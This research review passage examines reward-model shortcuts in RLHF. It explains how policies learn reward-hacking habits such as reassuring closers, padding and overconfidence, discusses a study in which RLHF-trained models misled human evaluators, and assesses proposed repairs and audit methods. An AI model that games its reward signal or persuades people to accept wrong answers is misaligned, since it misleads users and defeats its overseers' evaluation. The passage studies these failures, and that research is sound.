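A judge can also use the recording and still reward the wrong thing. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, compared pairs of spoken sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one more richly worded. Five judges of speech quality preferred the richer version 71 percent of the time on average, compared with 55 percent for human listeners. Padding the concise recording with silence made the judges favor it less, so length alone wasn't the cause. Removing the audio would not have revealed this bias, because the bias depends on the judges using the recording.

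## What happens when such a signal is used in training, and do the repairs work?

When a judge that relies on a shortcut grades a benchmark, it gets some comparisons wrong, but its errors don't change the responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes to earn higher scores, so it writes more of whatever the shortcut rewards. Researchers have proposed several ways to train reward models that rely less on such shortcuts. These repairs raise benchmark scores, but there is much less evidence that they make reward models use the prompt more.

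### How a small bias becomes a large change

A policy can earn the part of a reward that depends only on the response on every prompt by learning one behavior. Suppose a policy answers 100 kinds of prompt. A correct answer earns 2 points but requires different knowledge for each kind, while a reassuring closing sentence earns 0.2 points on any prompt. After some training, the policy has learned to add the sentence to every response and to answer five more kinds of prompt correctly.

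| What the policy learned | Points per prompt | Kinds of prompt affected | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing sentence | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The closing sentence is worth only 9 percent of the 2.2 points available on each prompt, but it accounts for two-thirds of the policy's gain and appears in every response.

The habit is also easier to discover than the correct answer to a hard prompt, and training can only reward responses that the policy samples. Suppose the training algorithm samples eight responses to each prompt and compares their scores. If the policy already adds the closing sentence 10 percent of the time, the sentence appears in at least one of the eight responses for 57 percent of prompts. If the policy answers a hard prompt correctly once in 1,000 attempts, at least one of the eight responses is correct only 0.8 percent of the time.

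Developers usually limit how far the policy can move by adding a penalty for departing from the original policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard formula for the policy that best balances reward against this penalty:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If two responses differ only in the closing sentence, and that sentence adds 0.2 to the reward, training multiplies the odds of the response with the sentence by exp(0.2/β). With β at 0.2, the share of responses with the sentence rises from 10 to 23 percent. With β at 0.05, it rises from 10 to 86 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that people prefer the response with the sentence only 55 percent of the time, so training on a slight preference can put the sentence in most responses.

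The formula would raise the share of correct answers even more, because they earn more points. But it describes the end point of ideal training, and a real policy may learn the habit long before it learns to answer correctly.

### A reward model that never received the story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing people but not at the task. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. After training, people's false positive rate, or how often they accepted wrong answers, rose by 24.1 percent on this task and by 18.3 percent on a programming task. They presented this as an unintended effect of standard training.

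In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the paper's code and reported that the reward models for the reading task never received the story. The models received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so they couldn't check the argument against the text but could still reward it for sounding plausible.

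The policy usually lacked the evidence too. The code cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the reviewers repeated the original training, the policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The code also cut off the task description in roughly a third of the programming problems.

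The reviewers then reran the reading task with one of the paper's two reward models, the one trained on general chat preferences. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the policy, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts to make the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52 to 50 percent.

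As a control, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so learning the task required the full story, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. In their summary, the reviewers attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but the control suggests that the older model or the original prompts also contributed.

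Wen and colleagues replied to the review that they had left the story out deliberately, because human supervisors often lack the time to check a long text and the reward model was meant to imitate them. They added that many training frameworks shorten inputs, and that they had never instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for it. The reviewers point out that the paper didn't mention these choices.

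The reviewers weakened the claim that standard training leads people to accept more wrong answers. They did not refute the finding that people did so in this experiment, because they did not repeat the human study. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when the reward model lacks the text it needs to check an answer. Checking that the whole input reached the scorer would have revealed the problem before training began.

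### Adding responses from other prompts

In ordinary preference data, both responses in a pair are usually on topic, so a reward model rarely has to check whether a response fits its prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, add mismatched responses by shuffling the dataset twice and giving each prompt the responses from two other examples. Each prompt then has six responses, which form 15 pairs.

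| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own two responses | 1 | The original label |
| One of its own and one from another prompt | 8 | Its own response wins |
| Two from other prompts | 6 | Tie |

The ties directly discourage the part of the reward that depends only on the response. The same two responses appear under their own prompt, where one wins, and again under a prompt from a different example, where they should tie. A scorer that ignores the prompt gives them the same reward gap both times, so it can't fit both labels.

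The headline results are all benchmark scores. The repair raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. Liu and colleagues also used the ordinary and repaired reward models to train policies with direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the repair raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 33.46 to 52.49 percent.

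Liu and colleagues argue from a causal model that the added pairs stop artifacts from influencing the preference. But a scorer could fit all the added labels and still use a shortcut. Suppose it gives any off-topic response 0 points, and when the responses are on topic, it gives "96" 6 points and the surface-area formula 7. Under a prompt about cat names, both responses score 0 and tie. Under a prompt about cubes, each beats an off-topic response. Yet the scorer still ranks the formula above "96" when the user asks for a number. A test with unrelated prompts would now show no gap between the two responses, so the repair could cause a test meant to find the bias to miss it.

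Some of the added labels may also be wrong. If a user asks for something dangerous, the rejected response may be the one that helps. The labeling rule still ranks it above a refusal taken from another example, even if that refusal would suit both prompts. This could explain why accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs fell when Lu and colleagues reran the method, from 89.73 to 80.95 percent for a reward model with 9 billion parameters and from 83.24 to 68.92 percent for one with 2 billion. They had to adapt the method to a different type of reward model, which may also have contributed.

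### Training first on pairs with a small response-only gap

Mao and colleagues keep the original pairs but change when the reward model trains on them. At each step, they use their decomposition to calculate how strongly the model favors the chosen response regardless of the prompt. A clustering algorithm separates the pairs where this preference is weak from those where it is strong. The model trains on the weak-preference pairs, and the others return to the pool for a limited number of later attempts.

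If the response-only gap is large, the model can order the pair without the prompt, and further training on that pair could strengthen its reliance on the response alone. Small gaps include negative ones, where the response-only part favors the rejected response. Training on these pairs either corrects that reliance or teaches the model to use the prompt.

On the length-biased data used to test the decomposition, this raised average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6 to 55.8 percent. The larger experiments used 300,000 ordinary preference pairs and compared the method with Liu and colleagues' repair. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in percent.

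| Base model | Ordinary training | Liu and colleagues' repair | Mao and colleagues' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| Mistral 7B | 66 | 70 | 75 |

The repaired reward models also selected better responses. When the models selected from 32 responses, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8 percent with an ordinary reward model, 41.1 percent with Liu and colleagues' repair and 44.7 percent with Mao and colleagues'.

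Mao and colleagues ran a kind of partial-input test on their repair. On the artificially biased datasets, they plotted the prompt-dependent and response-only parts of the reward gap during training. With the repair, the pairs stayed clustered around a positive prompt-dependent gap and a small response-only gap. But the training procedure used the response-only gap to choose its pairs, so a good result on that measure is weaker evidence than one on an independent test. For the larger models, they report benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies.

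### Penalizing responses that don't reveal the request

Lu and colleagues use the decoder that tries to recover a prompt's meaning from a response. They add its error to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(reward gap + k × (error for chosen response − error for rejected response))

The constant k sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chosen response reveals the request better, so its error is lower and the added term is −1. The reward model then needs a gap of 3 to reach the loss that a gap of 2 would normally give. If the chosen response has the higher error, a smaller gap is enough. The model therefore learns to give higher rewards to responses that reveal the request, and it doesn't need the decoder after training.

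A proper refusal can look off-topic, so Lu and colleagues turn off the penalty for pairs in which the chosen response has a much higher error than the rejected one. These pairs make up about 7 percent of the training data. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy, in percent, of reward models based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Training | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
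| Ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
| Liu and colleagues' repair | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
| Lu and colleagues' repair | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |

The older repair alone therefore achieved three-quarters of the 3.6-point gain. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the older repair scored higher, at 75.51 percent against 74.54. Lu and colleagues report results for the best-performing value of k. If they chose that value by its RewardBench score, the comparison is biased toward their method.

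They also tested the reward models on rewritten responses. In one test, they lengthened good responses, then made a shorter version of each with the same content. The ordinary reward model preferred the shorter version in 24.6 percent of pairs, and the repaired one did so in 48.0 percent, close to the 50 percent that would indicate no preference. In another test, both responses were long, but one drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary model chose the on-topic response 50.0 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and the repaired model chose it 64.2 percent of the time.

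The off-topic test is good evidence that the repaired model is more sensitive to whether a response fits its topic. But the test changes the response rather than the prompt, so the model could also do well by detecting that a response strays from its own subject. Changing the prompt while keeping both responses the same would rule this out.

### Training against known shortcuts

Other repairs start from a list of suspected shortcuts. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, introduce PRISM, which measures features such as length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy in every response. Its loss requires a larger reward gap when the chosen and rejected responses have similar features, since the shortcuts can't explain the preference in those cases. The loss also penalizes any correlation between the rewards and each feature across a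 batch of responses.

PRISM scored 87.8 percent on RewardBench with Llama 3 8B. The paper lists 83.6 percent for ordinary training, but the four category scores beside that figure average 84.7, so the gain is about 3 points. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors despite differences in style, PRISM scored 71.0 percent, and the best existing model in the table scored 70.1. On its hardest pairs, where surface cues are least reliable, PRISM scored 46.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, while one existing model scored 53.0.

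Ye and colleagues also measured how the repaired model's rewards correlated with length, tone and sycophancy on RM-Bench. These correlations were close to zero, while an ordinary reward model's rewards correlated strongly with length. This shows that PRISM did what it was trained to do, but not that its rewards depend more on the prompt. GPT-4o also rated creativity and helpfulness for the method, and penalizing a correlation with helpfulness could remove something the reward is supposed to measure.

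A reward model can also rely on a shortcut that has zero correlation with its rewards. For example, if it prefers medium-length responses and penalizes short and long ones equally, its rewards may have no correlation with length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by reducing the mutual information between a reward model's internal state and the listed features, which also covers nonlinear relationships. The method still requires someone to name the features first.

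*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests for shortcuts while the reward model is training. It uses fixed rules to make versions of the chosen response with plainer formatting, wording or tone, and keeps the prompt and rejected response the same. If the edits greatly change the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, or reverse the preference, the pair gets less weight in training. For example, if the gap falls by 0.4, from 1.5 to 1.1, the pair's weight is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. The minimum weight is 0.1.

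This raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hardest pairs from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. The overall gains were 4.1 and 2.0 points. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one gained 0.1.

The repaired models' reward gaps also changed less when the researchers made such edits. This counterfactual test changes only the response, not the prompt. A reward model could therefore pass it by scoring every response on general quality, regardless of formatting, tone or the prompt.

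### What else could explain the gains?

In visual question answering, several methods raised scores on VQA-CP by training models to focus on image regions that people had marked as relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, found that random, irrelevant regions gave similar gains. They concluded that the training had reduced overfitting to common answers rather than improving the models' use of the image. Teney and colleagues found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that other gains on VQA-CP came from exploiting the way it rearranges answers between the training and test sets.

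The reward model repairs need the same kind of control. A researcher could test Mao and colleagues' method by holding back the same number of pairs at random, and the decoder penalty by giving each pair the decoding errors from another pair. If accuracy rose just as much with the control, better use of the prompt could not explain the gain.

The DynaCF experiments include a control close to this. When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, RM-Bench accuracy fell from the 69.0 percent of ordinary training to 66.4 percent. Recalculating the weights throughout training raised it to 73.1 percent. The gain therefore depends on which pairs get less weight at each stage, not just on giving some pairs less weight.

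Differences in training can also be larger than the effect of a repair. Mao and colleagues' repair raised their ordinary reward model's score on RewardBench from 72 percent to 82. Ye and colleagues' table includes an ordinary reward model, also based on Llama 3 8B, that averages 84.7. It seems to have been trained on the same collection of preference data, of which Mao and colleagues used less than half. More data or better settings may therefore have improved accuracy as much as the repair did.

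The table summarizes the main evidence for each repair beyond the reward model's benchmark accuracy.

| Repair | Further evidence | Input that the test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from other prompts (Liu and colleagues) | Benchmark scores of the resulting policies | None |
| Small response-only gaps first (Mao and colleagues) | Response-only gaps on artificially biased data | Prompt |
| Decoder penalty (Lu and colleagues) | Preference between rewritten responses | Response |
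| PRISM (Ye and colleagues) | Correlation with listed shortcuts | None |
| DynaCF | Stability after surface edits | Response |

Only the test by Mao and colleagues changes the prompt. The repair for image-and-text reward models had somewhat better support because its developers showed that it narrowed the gap between pairs a text-only model got right and pairs that model got wrong. A stronger test of all these repairs would use prompts that reverse the correct order of two on-topic responses, as RMGAP does.

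### When the pressure moves to another bias

A repair that removes one bias from a reward model may not improve the policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from a Skywork model, minus a penalty for length. They did four training runs at each of two penalty strengths and four without the penalty. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the length penalty caused both changes.

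The formula for the ideal policy shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy starts with equal shares of plain, long and confident responses, and β is 0.05. The reward model gives a bonus of 0.3 for length and 0.2 for confidence.

| Response | Reward before repair | Share after training | Reward after repair | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 1.8% |
| Long | 0.3 | 87.9% | 0 | 1.8% |
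| Confident | 0.2 | 11.9% | 0.2 | 96.5% |

The repair removes the length bonus and leaves the confidence bonus unchanged. Confident responses still become dominant because long responses no longer receive a competing bonus. An audit of the reward model on a fixed set of pairs would correctly show that the length bias had disappeared and the confidence bias had not grown.

A simpler possible explanation is that the length penalty caused the overconfidence directly, without the reward model giving any bonus for confidence. A policy can shorten its responses by leaving out expressions of doubt, and shorter responses also leave less room to work out an answer. The policy got worse under either explanation, but comparing the reward model's scores for confident and cautious responses of equal length would help to separate them.

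Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on a fixed audit dataset can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias or overcorrects it. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the dataset. The policy may write responses unlike any in the dataset, and the repaired reward model may score those wrongly. Targeting several shortcuts at once doesn't solve the problem if the auditor still tests only on the original data. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none that reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had gone rather than moved.

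They prove that an auditor can distinguish these outcomes by also examining the optimized policy's responses, provided the auditor measures true reward and the other relevant features. They recommend starting from at least two policies, applying best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning to each, and reporting changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. An auditor could run the prompt swaps and counterfactual edits on the same responses, because a reward model that uses the prompt on its original test pairs may not use it when scoring responses from a policy optimized against it.
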